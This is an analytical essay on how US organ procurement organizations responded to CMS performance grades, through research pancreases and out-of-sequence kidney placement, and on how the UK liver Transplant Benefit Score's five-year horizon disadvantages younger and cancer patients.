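The IOTA model pays hospitals for transplanting more kidneys, but hospitals can only transplant what OPOs recover. CMS grades each OPO by counting the donors and organs it obtains and comparing them with the number of deaths in its region. It can't grade OPOs on how their patients do, because OPOs have no waiting lists. The grades gave OPOs a reason to find more donors, as CMS intended, but also to send pancreases to laboratories and to skip patients near the top of the match run.

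### Two rates and three tiers

Under the older rules, OPOs reported their own counts of potential donors, so an OPO could improve its results by reporting fewer. CMS adopted new measures in late 2020 and summarized them in *Organ Procurement Organization (OPO) Conditions for Coverage Final Rule* (2020).

*Impact of CMS Final Rule on Organ Procurement Organization Metrics* (Miller, Wood and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for both rates. The denominator in each is the number of potential donors, which CMS takes from death records by counting everyone in the region who died in a hospital at 75 or younger from a cause consistent with donation.

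- The donation rate is the number of donors divided by the number of potential donors. A donor is someone from whom surgeons transplanted at least one organ, or whose pancreas went to research.
- The transplantation rate is the number of organs transplanted divided by the number of potential donors, with an adjustment for age. A pancreas sent to research counts as a transplanted organ.

An OPO can't do much to change death records, so this denominator is much harder to game than the old one. But it is also cruder, because almost all donors die while on a ventilator, and a death certificate doesn't show whether the patient was on one.

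CMS compares each of an OPO's two rates with those of all OPOs in the previous year and assigns the OPO to one of three tiers based on the worse result.

| Tier | The OPO's rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not significantly below the previous year's 75th percentile | Keeps its region |
| 2 | Significantly below the 75th percentile, but not the median | Must compete with other OPOs to keep its region |
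| 3 | Significantly below the median | Loses its certification |

Requiring a statistically significant shortfall favors small OPOs. Suppose the median donation rate is 10%, and two OPOs each obtain donors from 9% of potential donors. The smaller one has 1,000 potential donors, so it has 90 donors instead of the 100 it would have at the median rate. An OPO with a true rate of 10% would do that badly about one year in six, so the smaller OPO avoids tier 3. The larger one has 5,000 potential donors and 450 donors instead of 500. Chance would produce that result only about one year in a hundred, so the larger OPO is placed in tier 3 with the same rate.

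The first certification period under these rules runs from 2022 through 2026. When most of the behavior described below took place, no OPO had yet lost its region through the tiers, and OPOs were responding to a penalty several years away.

### Pancreases that count as transplants

Researchers use donated pancreases to study islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin, in the hope of treating diabetes. Federal law requires CMS to count pancreases used for islet research when it certifies OPOs. CMS counted each one the same as a transplanted heart or kidney.

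Suppose an OPO has 2,000 potential donors and obtains 600 organs for transplant from 200 of them. It then starts sending pancreases to a laboratory, 28 from people who are already donors and four from people whose other organs nobody can use.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counted donors | 200 | 204 |
| Donation rate | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Counted organs | 600 | 632 |
| Organs per 100 potential donors | 30.0 | 31.6 |
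| Organs that patients received | 600 | 600 |

Without the age adjustment, the transplantation rate rises by 5% even though no more patients have received an organ. These proportions are close to the national averages that Miller and colleagues found after the rule.

Research pancreases rose from 1.7% of counted organs in the 26 months before CMS published the rule on December 2, 2020, to 5.1% in the 26 months after. In the last year of the second period, the rate was 7.05%. Donors who provided only a research pancreas rose from 0.22% of all counted donors to 1.83%. CMS had noted 579 research pancreases in 2018, equal to 1.73% of transplants, and projected a similar share in later years.

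The increase varied widely among OPOs. The share of counted organs that were research pancreases rose at 36 of 58 OPOs, including five where it rose by more than ten percentage points, and fell at 19. At the OPO with the highest share, research pancreases made up 20.3% of counted organs, enough to raise its transplantation rate by about a quarter. Some OPOs may have had less opportunity to increase their share because no center in their region does pancreas research.

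Miller and colleagues conclude that some OPOs responded to the incentive. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out a surge in demand from diabetes researchers, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if such a surge began just as CMS published its rule and tripled the national share in about two years.

They also recalculated the 2021 tiers without research pancreases, and six of 57 OPOs changed tier. Four moved down, one of them to the lowest tier. Research pancreases had made up more than 9% of the organs for three of those four. The other two OPOs moved up from tier 3 to tier 2. Research pancreases made up 1% or less of their organs, but other OPOs' research pancreases had raised the median they had to reach. An OPO that didn't use the loophole could therefore lose its certification because others did.

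OPOs can fairly say that Congress wanted these pancreases counted and that CMS wrote the definition. An OPO that sent more pancreases to real research projects broke no rule, and islet research may help people with diabetes. But the transplantation rate is supposed to measure how well OPOs get organs to patients, and these pancreases went to research instead.

In 2024, CMS clarified that a research pancreas counts only if it is used for research on islet cells. That narrowed the loophole, but an OPO's records might not show what a laboratory did with the organ. In *Organ Procurement Organizations (OPOs) Conditions for Coverage Revisions* (2026), CMS proposed new record-keeping "to make sure that OPOs are engaged in legitimate research". The records would include approval from an ethics board or similar body.

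The same proposal would remove research pancreases from the transplantation rate but keep them in the donation rate, because of the statute. In the example above, the transplantation rate would return to 30.0 and the donation rate would stay at 10.2%. The 28 pancreases from existing donors would no longer raise either rate, so most of the incentive would disappear. The OPO would still have a reason to look for people who can donate only a pancreas, since each would count as a full donor.

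### Skipping down the list

The transplantation rate also counts a kidney the same whether it goes to the first person on the match run or the thousandth, so an OPO can protect its rate by placing a kidney out of sequence. The OPO enters a code for the candidates it skips, and the hospital it calls can give the kidney to any of its own patients. The hospitals whose patients were skipped may never learn that the kidney was available.

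In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) counted the kidneys transplanted this way. For donors who had one kidney placed in the normal order and the other out of sequence, the last column of the table gives the typical point on the list at which the OPO began skipping candidates.

| Year | Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Median position where skipping began |
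|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 393 |
| 2021 | 789 | 66 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 |

The 2024 figure is 22.6% of that year's deceased-donor kidney transplants. In 2020, OPOs usually tried hundreds of candidates before they stopped following the list. By 2024, they typically stopped after fewer than 30 candidates at about ten hospitals. Researchers often call a kidney hard to place only after 100 candidates have turned it down.

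Many of these kidneys weren't of especially poor quality. In 2024 the median KDPI was 64% where OPOs placed both of a donor's kidneys out of sequence, and 55% where they placed only one that way. Over the whole period, 11.4% of the kidneys in the second group had a KDPI of 20% or below, which put them among those expected to last longest.

Official records also made out-of-sequence transplants hard to count. OPTN has specific codes for out-of-sequence offers, but some OPOs used the code for "other" and typed the reason into a text box. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* identified 122 such transplants from those entries in 2021 and 430 in 2023. The 2023 cases were 12% of all out-of-sequence transplants that year, and a count based only on the specific codes would have missed them. Five OPOs accounted for 66% of the miscoded transplants in 2023. This suggests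 that a few organizations had their own way of filling in the form, but it doesn't show whether they meant to hide anything. An OPO that wanted to hide the practice would probably not have typed "out of sequence" in the box. Yu and colleagues searched the text entries for similar phrases, so their totals include many of these cases.

### Two kidneys from the same donor

OPOs defend skipping as a way to save kidneys that would otherwise go unused. Yu and colleagues tested whether the skipped kidneys were harder to place by looking at 4,313 donors who each had one kidney transplanted in sequence and one out of sequence. A donor's two kidneys have the same age, medical history and KDPI.

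Hospitals accepted the first kidney at a median position of 9 on the list, while the second went to a patient at a median position of 462.

| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of recipient | 57 | 60 |
| Median years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
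| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Median hours without blood supply | 19.4 | 24.1 |

Some of these gaps follow directly from skipping people on the list. The list is ordered mostly by waiting time, so people further down have usually spent less time on dialysis. Women may be losing out partly because pregnancy can leave antibodies that make a match harder to find. The match run gives patients extra priority for this, but an out-of-sequence offer does not. These explanations don't make the effect any fairer. Skipping moved kidneys away from people who had waited longest and toward people with private insurance and shorter waits, and the hospitals that chose the recipients didn't have to follow any ranking.

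Patient and graft survival did not differ significantly between the two groups. The out-of-sequence kidneys were slightly less likely to be slow to start working, despite almost five more hours on ice. However, their recipients had spent less time on dialysis, which may make these kidneys look slightly better than they were.

Yu and colleagues argue that neither organ quality nor timing seems to explain why OPOs skipped patients on the list. Hospitals' stated reasons for refusing kidneys support this argument. When an OPO began skipping before position 100, hospitals had more often refused for reasons related to the patient, such as a failed compatibility test, and less often for reasons related to the kidney.

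This evidence isn't conclusive, because two kidneys from one donor can differ. Of the out-of-sequence kidneys in these pairs, 57.7% were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are harder to sew in, so surgeons often prefer the left. One kidney may also have an injury or an unusual artery. Such differences could explain some of the skipping, but they can't easily explain a 17-fold rise in these split pairs within four years.

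The study includes only transplanted kidneys, so it can't show how many would have gone unused without skipping. National figures offer little support for the OPOs' defense. Out-of-sequence transplants rose 14-fold between 2020 and 2024, but non-use in 2024 was still far above its level a decade before. Skipping didn't stop that rise, though non-use might have risen even more without it, because OPOs were also recovering kidneys from older donors.

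### What the grades explain

The 2020 grades are not the only possible cause of the increase in out-of-sequence allocation, which was already under way in 2019, before CMS finalized them. A study by He and colleagues found that about one in 45 transplanted organs was allocated out of sequence in 2018 and nearly one in five in 2024. It lists several other causes from around the same time, including that OPOs were recovering more high-KDPI kidneys and more organs from donors whose hearts had stopped. Hospitals were also refusing kidneys that fit the acceptance preferences they had filed.

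The biggest alternative explanation is the wider sharing of kidneys, which Mohan and colleagues link to non-use. Wider sharing began in March 2021, three months after CMS published its rule. An OPO with more hospitals to call could have started skipping patients on the waiting list for that reason alone.

National trends can't separate the effects of the new sharing rules from those of the new grades, because both applied everywhere. Comparing OPOs with good and bad grades helps most, because the grades threatened only those with bad ones. Bae, Sweat and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Organ Procurement Following the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Performance Evaluations*, using the first grades, released in September 2021. After the grades were released, low-performing OPOs recovered more organs and narrowed the gap with high performers, but they also placed more organs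 out of sequence.

The grades probably caused some of the skipping, since a change in sharing rules doesn't obviously explain why low performers in particular would behave differently after a bad report. It is unclear how much they caused, because low performers may have worked in areas where the new sharing rules caused more trouble. Good grades also didn't prevent the practice, since all 56 OPOs were splitting pairs of kidneys in this way by 2024.

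Hospitals also have an incentive to accept out-of-sequence kidneys, because doing so can improve their acceptance ratios. When an OPO skipped the list, the hospital that received the organ was usually a willing participant.

### The 2025 crackdown

In 2025, HRSA directed the OPTN to bring out-of-sequence allocation under control, and a public dashboard began to track it. The rate fell from about 20% to 9% by early 2026. CMS also warned in January 2026 that OPOs may depart from the list only when necessary to keep an organ from being wasted. The OPTN is also planning formal rules for placing difficult kidneys quickly.

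Kidney non-use fell in 2025, when OPOs did less skipping. It should have risen if skipping had been saving many kidneys. The number of kidney transplants barely changed. Accounts differ on whether a reported drop of 116 covers all kidney transplants or only those from deceased donors, but it is roughly half a percent either way.

This is the best evidence so far that much of the skipping was unnecessary, but it is far from conclusive. Deceased donation also dipped in 2025. If OPOs recovered fewer of the kidneys that hospitals were likely to refuse, non-use would have fallen regardless of how closely they followed the list. In July 2025, the IOTA model also began rewarding about half the country's kidney programs for transplant volume, which could have reduced non-use too. Comparing the OPOs that cut back most on skipping with those that had done little of it would be more informative than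 the national totals.

The dashboard rate could also fall because OPOs changed what they wrote down. Free-text entries already hid some cases when nobody penalized the practice, and OPOs now have a much stronger reason to avoid the official codes. A fall of more than half is probably too large to be mostly miscoding, since text entries accounted for only 12% of the total in 2023. Still, auditors would need to check the match runs, including offers that OPOs never made.

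### More donors, many of them older

CMS regards the grades as a success. It reports that donors increased by 31% and transplants by 25% in four years. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of OPOs in tier 1 rose from 15 to 30, and the number in tier 3 fell from 24 to 10.

These are large gains, but donation was already growing quickly before the rule. OPTN counted 9,971 deceased donors in 2016 and 12,588 in 2020, a rise of 26% over the four years before the grades could have had much effect. If that trend had continued, most of CMS's 31% would have happened anyway. It might not have continued, though, since the early gains may have been the easiest to make.

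The comparison by Bae, Sweat and colleagues is better evidence that the grades did some good, because the increase was greater among the OPOs under threat. Part of it may be regression toward the average, since an OPO that ranked low partly through bad luck will tend to do better the next year. But much of the improvement in low performers' transplant rates came from older donors, and a change in luck wouldn't lead an OPO to start recovering organs from a different kind of donor.

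Those extra donors yield fewer usable organs. If CMS's two percentages both describe deceased donation, the number of transplants per donor fell by about 5%. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a 70-year-old donor who provides one good liver has saved someone's life. An OPO that ignored such donors to protect its yield was making a mistake. The transplantation rate gives OPOs no credit for an unused kidney, so it doesn't reward recovering organs at random. The donation rate is less strict, because a donor counts in full if one organ is transplanted, however many others go unused.

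The improvement in the tiers is weaker evidence than the growth in donors. Research pancreases counted toward the tiers from 2021 through 2023, when their numbers were rising fast. The thresholds also come from the previous year, so when national numbers are growing steadily, an OPO could beat last year's median without gaining on any of its peers.

### The case against the method

OPOs object that the grades hold them responsible for other people's decisions. In March 2026 comments to CMS, AOPO (2026) pointed out that results also depend on donor hospitals, transplant centers and logistics. This is clearly true of the transplantation rate, since an OPO can recover an excellent kidney and have every center refuse it. It is less true of the donation rate, although an OPO can lose a donor when a hospital reports a dying patient too late.

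OPOs also serve different populations. Lopez, Mohan and Schold (2023), in *Population Characteristics and Organ Procurement Organization Performance Metrics*, regraded 58 OPOs for each year from 2018 to 2020 after adjusting for how deprived their areas were. Depending on the year, 9 to 16 of the OPOs (15.5% to 27.6%) changed tier. When the adjustment included the age of the people who died, the range was 19.0% to 31.0%. A grade that changes this often under a reasonable adjustment is an unreliable basis for closing an organization.

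However, an adjustment for poverty could also excuse bad service. If families in poor areas donate less often because the OPO sends fewer staff there, or sends them later, the adjustment would attribute the OPO's own failure to the population. Lopez and colleagues' results show that the choice matters a great deal, but not which version is right. To determine that, researchers would need to know how OPOs treated similar families in different places.

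In *Recently Released CMS OPO Performance Report Is Flawed*, New England Donor Services objects that CMS placed it in tier 2 even though its donors increased by 80% between 2020 and 2024 and transplants from them by 53%. It is right that the CMS report was out of date, since the 2025 grades used data from 2023. But the tiers don't measure growth, and an OPO that started far behind could grow by 80% and still obtain donors from a smaller share of deaths than its peers.

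AOPO projected that OPOs serving 71.5% of the US population would face decertification or competition by the end of 2026. The figure combines two very different outcomes, since a tier 2 OPO may win its competition and continue operating. It also seems hard to reconcile with CMS's count of 30 OPOs in tier 1. The two figures may use data from different years. The statistical test may also explain some of the gap, because it allows large OPOs less margin for chance, so they fall into the lower tiers more easily.

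AOPO has been developing alternative performance measures with 53 OPOs and a consulting firm. In November 2026 it submitted three more for national endorsement, as it announced in *Organ Procurement Organizations Submit Three New Performance Measures for National Endorsement* (2026). Organizations facing closure know better than anyone how the present measures can be gamed, but they also have an interest in different ones, so outside review is essential.

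### When the donor is still a patient

Neither rate measures how an OPO treats potential donors or their families. In July 2025 the federal health department published findings about the OPO in Kentucky that later became part of Network for Hope. HRSA had reviewed 351 cases in which donation was authorized but did not go ahead, and found concerning features in 103. In 73 cases, the patient showed neurological signs incompatible with donation, and at least 28 patients may not have been dead when staff began the procurement process.

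HRSA chose cases in which the donation had stopped, and those are more likely than others to involve a patient who was recovering or whose condition staff had misjudged, so these figures don't mean that 29% of all donors were in danger. In many of the cases, someone stopped the donation in time. Even a few such cases are alarming, because the public agrees to donation on the understanding that doctors will try to save the patient first.

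The cases don't establish that pressure from the grades caused the errors. The suspicion is natural, because an OPO gets credit only if a donation goes ahead, and a tier 3 rating threatens everyone's job. But donations that stopped added nothing to the OPO's rates, and poor training or bad supervision could produce the same errors without any grades. The narrower fault in the grades is that an OPO could reach tier 1 while treating patients like this.

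CMS has tried to address the problem with prohibitions, without changing the formula. In March, after reports that some OPOs had pressured grieving families, CMS (2026) announced guidance that bars OPOs from influencing when doctors withdraw life support or declare death. The guidance also requires inspectors to cite a violation even if the OPO has already corrected it. The later move to decertify Network for Hope went further, and Mukherjee notes that it could disrupt donation in four states.

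The safety cases may also have reduced donation. Deceased donation dipped in 2025 after more than a decade of growth, and donor numbers in Germany fell after news of the liver scandal there. If distrust caused part of the 2025 dip, an OPO that pushes too hard for donations can reduce the number available to every other OPO.

### A rule still waiting

*Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2026), which CMS published on January 30, proposes revisions to the 2020 rule but would keep the three tiers. Besides the change to research pancreases, it would require OPOs to track how they handle "medically complex" donors, including all donors whose hearts had stopped and those with a high KDPI. It would also define "unsound medical practices", which can justify closing an OPO urgently, to include failures in evaluating patients and allocating organs.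 This would let CMS act on unsafe care and improper skipping of patients without waiting for an OPO to receive a poor tier rating.

CMS would also grade each region separately when an OPO runs more than one, so an OPO could lose a failing region and keep a successful one. Some OPOs will probably end up with several regions as they compete for and win those that others have lost.

CMS projected a final rule for late 2026 but did not appear to have issued one by early December. CMS plans to decide on tier 2 and tier 3 OPOs after the rule takes effect, 60 days after publication. Even a rule published in December would take effect after the OPOs' current agreements expire in January 2027, so CMS will probably have to use its power to extend them.

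OPOs have challenged the 2020 rule in court. Crowell & Moring's *Jurisdiction Under Scrutiny in OPO Challenge to 2020 Final Rule* (2026) reports four federal cases as of June. In the first, in the Middle District of Florida, CMS argued that OPOs had to lose their certification and go through its appeals process before they could sue. The OPOs replied that a tier 2 organization could lose its region in a competition without ever getting an appeal. CMS relied on the proposed rule, under which such an OPO would remain certified without a region until the next cycle ends in 2030, and could appeal if CMS decertified it then. By that point the OPO would have gone four years without a region, and an appeal would do little to save it.

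A Florida judge had given the rule a "green light" by October 2026, according to Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'*. The ruling, probably in this case, leaves CMS free to go ahead. The judge did not necessarily find the measures sound, because CMS mainly argued that the court had no power to hear the challenge yet. If the court accepted that argument, OPOs can raise the same objections again after CMS acts against them.

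The tiers have already affected decisions outside the certification process. In March 2026, a federal court in Nevada upheld CMS's decision to let a hospital switch to a different OPO, according to Crowell & Moring's *OPO Hospital Waiver Litigation* (2026). The hospital's former OPO had complained that CMS relied on interim tier results and ignored other evidence of the OPO's performance. An OPO can therefore lose a hospital and its donors because of interim results.

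## The British liver score and its five-year horizon

The formula that allocates many of Britain's donated livers counts only the first five years after a transplant, although the operation can give a young patient decades of life. OPOs sent more pancreases to laboratories because a grade rewarded it. The liver formula's fault doesn't depend on anyone responding to the formula, and would remain even if every hospital reported every blood test honestly.

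Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace the problem to the formula's "target variable", the quantity its designers chose to predict. They chose the gain over five years as a proxy for the lifetime gain that most people would care about. Choosing the wrong target calls for different remedies from gaming. Auditors can catch a hospital that invents dialysis sessions, and a regulator can remove the reward for a needless heart pump. Audits won't fix a formula that leaves out part of the target, and better data may only make it predict the wrong quantity more precisely.

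Narayanan and colleagues quote feedback that a patient group gave officials in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group said a five-year limit would understate how much younger patients stood to gain. People can find this kind of fault before a formula is in use because they don't have to guess how hospitals will react.

### One prediction minus another

Before March 2018, a British liver that no top-priority patient needed went first to the transplant center responsible for the donor's area. Doctors there chose the recipient, as *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) began looking for a better system in 2013. According to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), NHSBT asked a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a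 patient joined the list.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that NHSBT considered three goals. Ranking by need prioritizes the sickest patients, ranking by utility prioritizes those who would live longest after a transplant, and ranking by benefit prioritizes those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. In November 2014 the working group recommended ranking by benefit.

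The Transplant Benefit Score uses one statistical model to predict how long a patient will live on the waiting list without a transplant, and another to predict how long the same patient would live with the liver on offer. The score is the second prediction minus the first. The models use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Because the score depends partly on the donor, the software ranks patients again for every liver.

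The predictions of survival with and without a transplant both stop at five years. Suppose 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, and the other 15% live for a year and a half on average. The average patient lives for about 4.5 of the five years. A group with 95% five-year survival would average about 4.8, only four months more. Doctors also list only patients they expect to live at least five years after the operation, which leaves even less room for differences. Survival without a transplant can range from a few days to nearly five years, so it largely determines the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score therefore mostly measures need, although the main argument for replacing the old system was that the new one would also predict survival after transplant.

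The score ranks only adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and only for livers from donors who died by brain-death criteria. Patients with other conditions that justify a transplant compete for a randomly chosen tenth of the livers that reach this stage of allocation, with priority by waiting time. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby center, which chooses the patient. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, the score directed 2,389 of 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors, or a little over a third, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The 2,389 excludes a few months of 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the ranking.

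### A patient of 30 and a patient of 65

Suppose two patients match the same liver, and that doctors somehow know exactly how long each would live.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant | 2.5 | 1 |
| Years left with a transplant | 32.5 | 13 |
| Gain within five years | 2.5 | 4 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 | 12 |

With the five-year limit, the 65-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain two and a half times as many years over a lifetime. With a ten-year limit, the 65-year-old would still come first, with a gain of 9 years compared with 7.5. Their gains would be equal only with a limit of 14.5 years.

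The limit removes any credit for a long life after transplant, so the patient with less time left without one ranks higher. If the 30-year-old also had just one year left without a transplant, both patients would gain four years within the limit and tie. How far the score favors older patients therefore depends on how much sooner they are predicted to die while waiting.

### Twice the score at the same severity

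The score predicts that they will die much sooner. In 2024, Attia, the same coauthors and several others published a second study, on age. They calculated scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, combining the patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on either MELD or UKELD, the British measure of severity based on blood tests. The median UKELD was 56 in both groups.

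| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival after a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups' predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant and by 26 days after one, so almost all of the older patients' advantage comes from the waiting-list model. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to expect an offer. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent. The American and Eurotransplant scores did not give older patients this advantage.

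These calculations cover patients at one Scottish center, so they are better evidence of how age affects the score than of who received livers nationally. Some young patients could score high enough for priority, but only if they were much sicker than an older person would have to be. This suggests that Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, slightly overstated the problem in telling the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough, however ill.

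The newspaper's investigation focused on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. As Narayanan and colleagues recount, she learned that doctors couldn't override the score and patients couldn't appeal it. She found out how the score treated age by entering her details into a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, one of Attia's coauthors, had built with his team.

### When cancer seemed to lengthen life

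Attia and colleagues simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added liver cancer and left everything else unchanged. Their predicted survival without a transplant typically doubled with a small tumor and rose by about half with a large one. Because longer predicted survival on the waiting list means a smaller predicted benefit from a transplant, developing cancer moved a patient down the ranking.

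A likely explanation, according to Narayanan and colleagues, is that the designers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. Each model might have been reasonable for its own group. People who join the list because of a tumor often have livers that still work fairly well, so as a group they may have survived longer. But their survival is no guide to that of a patient who has a badly failing liver and then develops a tumor. Reading through the weights in either model wouldn't have revealed the absurdity, which appeared only when researchers ran the same patient through both.

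In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). The formula may not have caused all of that difference, because a tumor can grow until a transplant is no longer worthwhile even if the liver is working well.

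Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Prasad and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also stressed that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Both points may be right, and the first could justify a lower rank for many cancer patients. But neither explains why a tumor should lengthen the same patient's predicted survival without a transplant.

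NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) had noticed part of the problem. In 2020, its paper for the liver advisory group, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, reported concern about the number of offers to cancer patients and discussed updating the models, which dated from 2014. When NHSBT simulated the new estimates, cancer patients came top of the ranking more often. The new estimates took effect in October 2022.

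In May 2023, NHSBT also stopped using hospital inpatient status in the score for patients without cancer. Hospitals decide whom to admit, so this removed one possible way to game the score, similar to what intensive care admission once allowed in the United States.

The revision kept the five-year limit. It is also unclear how well it worked for cancer patients. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement from seven patient groups, was still asking NHSBT in April 2025 whether the change had had its intended effect. (PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in a person's twenties or thirties.)

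### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The best evidence for the scheme is *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2024 evaluation by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who include members of the committee that developed the scheme. The paper describes how the designers chose the score. They fitted their models to national registry data, then simulated allocation for patients the models had not seen, using survival on the list, survival after transplant, or the difference between the two. They compared deaths and life-years under each method, and allocating by the difference performed best.

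Allen and colleagues found that in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients survived longer, counting from the day they joined the list. Survival after transplant did not get worse.

These are substantial benefits, and the seven patient groups accept that fewer people have died waiting. But NHSBT replaced regional allocation with a national ranking at the same time as it replaced doctors' choices with a score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from national sharing, a better measure of need, or both. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations. It is good evidence for the scheme as a whole, but it doesn't show that predicting five-year survival after transplant added anything.

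Later results are less clear. Among patients who joined the list in the three years to March 2017, 10% to 11% died or became too sick for a transplant within a year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Under the scheme, the figure has varied between 6% and 12%, so in at least one period it was no better than before.

Livers were also scarcer. Hospitals transplanted 819 livers from brain-dead donors in the year before the scheme and an average of about 657 a year afterward. This fall of a fifth came over a period that included the pandemic. As at the Charité in Berlin, the shortage could raise deaths however patients were ranked, so the later figures are weak evidence that the score has stopped helping. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly.

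### The charge of unfairness, premise by premise

The complaint that the score is unfair to young people combines a prediction, a choice of time horizon and a view about what liver allocation should achieve.

- Prediction: a transplant would add more years to many young patients' lives than to the lives of the older patients who outrank them.
- Horizon: the years after the fifth matter, and the score ignores them.
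- Aim: a liver should go to the patient who would gain the most life.
- Conclusion: the score ranks many young patients lower than it should.

After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates on the waiting list became roughly equal across ages. This suggests that older patients had been at greater risk of dying while they waited, as the score assumes. The size of that difference in risk is harder to establish. Attia's team warned that biases in the waiting-list data could distort the score's predictions.

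It is also not obvious that the young always gain the most over a longer period. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who received a liver with people who didn't, over a longer horizon than the British score uses.

| Age at transplant | Years with a transplant | Years without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
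| 30–49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
| 70 and over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

On these figures, patients in their thirties and forties gain hardly more than those in their fifties and sixties. The youngest adults gain less than either group because they live longer without a transplant. However, these averages also stop after a fixed period, so they leave out the later decades in which young recipients would have most of their advantage. Even so, the figures suggest that a moderately longer horizon might help the young less than its supporters expect, as in the example of the patients aged 30 and 65.

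The scheme's developers chose a five-year horizon because they had data for that period but not for longer follow-up. Later years still matter, because NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the scheme partly to increase the life-years gained from donated livers, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

A serious defense of the five-year horizon is that a formula projecting survival decades ahead might rank patients by its own errors. To measure survival 25 years after a transplant, researchers have to study operations from 25 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* cites the difficulty of predicting survival after treatment as one reason most countries have ranked liver patients by urgency instead.

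Uncertainty about survival beyond five years is a poor reason to count those years as zero. About 85% of recipients are still alive at five years, so counting zero amounts to a prediction that is wrong for most of them. Even a rough allowance for remaining life expectancy would probably be closer to the truth. Using one might still be unwise if small differences in an unreliable estimate would decide who got a liver.

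Someone might also reject the aim of maximizing life-years and think that a 65-year-old and a 30-year-old on the same list should have the same chance of living long enough to get a transplant. On that view, the equal death rates are a success, and a scheme that maximized life-years would let more older people die because they had less time left. This defense of the score doesn't require forecasting survival beyond the wait for a transplant.

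The patient group replied in 2015 that a death at a younger age is a greater loss and that younger people "have not yet had the chance to live their lives". This argument is partly about life-years and partly that everyone should get a reasonable span of life. Equal death rates also don't show what happens to people who survive a long wait. One patient in the joint statement received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, and had been too ill to work by the second year.

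The defense based on equal death rates makes the present score harder to justify. If the aim is to prevent deaths on the list, NHSBT has little need to predict survival after transplant, and a simpler urgency score might do as well. If the aim is to gain life-years, the five-year limit works against it in the patients with the most years to gain. The charge of unfairness is therefore more convincing against a scheme that promises life-years than against one that openly promises an equal chance of surviving the wait.

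### A redesign still to come

NHSBT reviewed the scheme in 2025. The seven patient groups asked it to give more weight to life-years beyond the fifth, to reconsider how the score uses age, and to include quality of life. The draft recommendations that September differed somewhat from these requests. According to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to the draft, the recommendations favored a need-based score that would add quality of life and other clinical factors to UKELD. The score would no longer use age as an "unadjusted variable". The draft also proposed a simpler formula, a tool for calculating scores, extra points for certain diagnoses, and an appeals process.

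A score based on need would remove the five-year problem because it would not predict survival after transplant. Young patients would still get no credit for the decades ahead of them, but they would no longer fall behind just because the formula expects people their age to survive longer on the list. However, if older patients die sooner at the same severity, more of them will die waiting under a score that ignores age.

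The additions could also bring back problems that the present score largely avoids. The draft acknowledged that nobody has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose. Symptoms such as fatigue and itching can ruin a patient's life, but they are easier to exaggerate than a blood test result. Extra points for a diagnosis could be set too high, as they were at first in the United States for small liver cancers.

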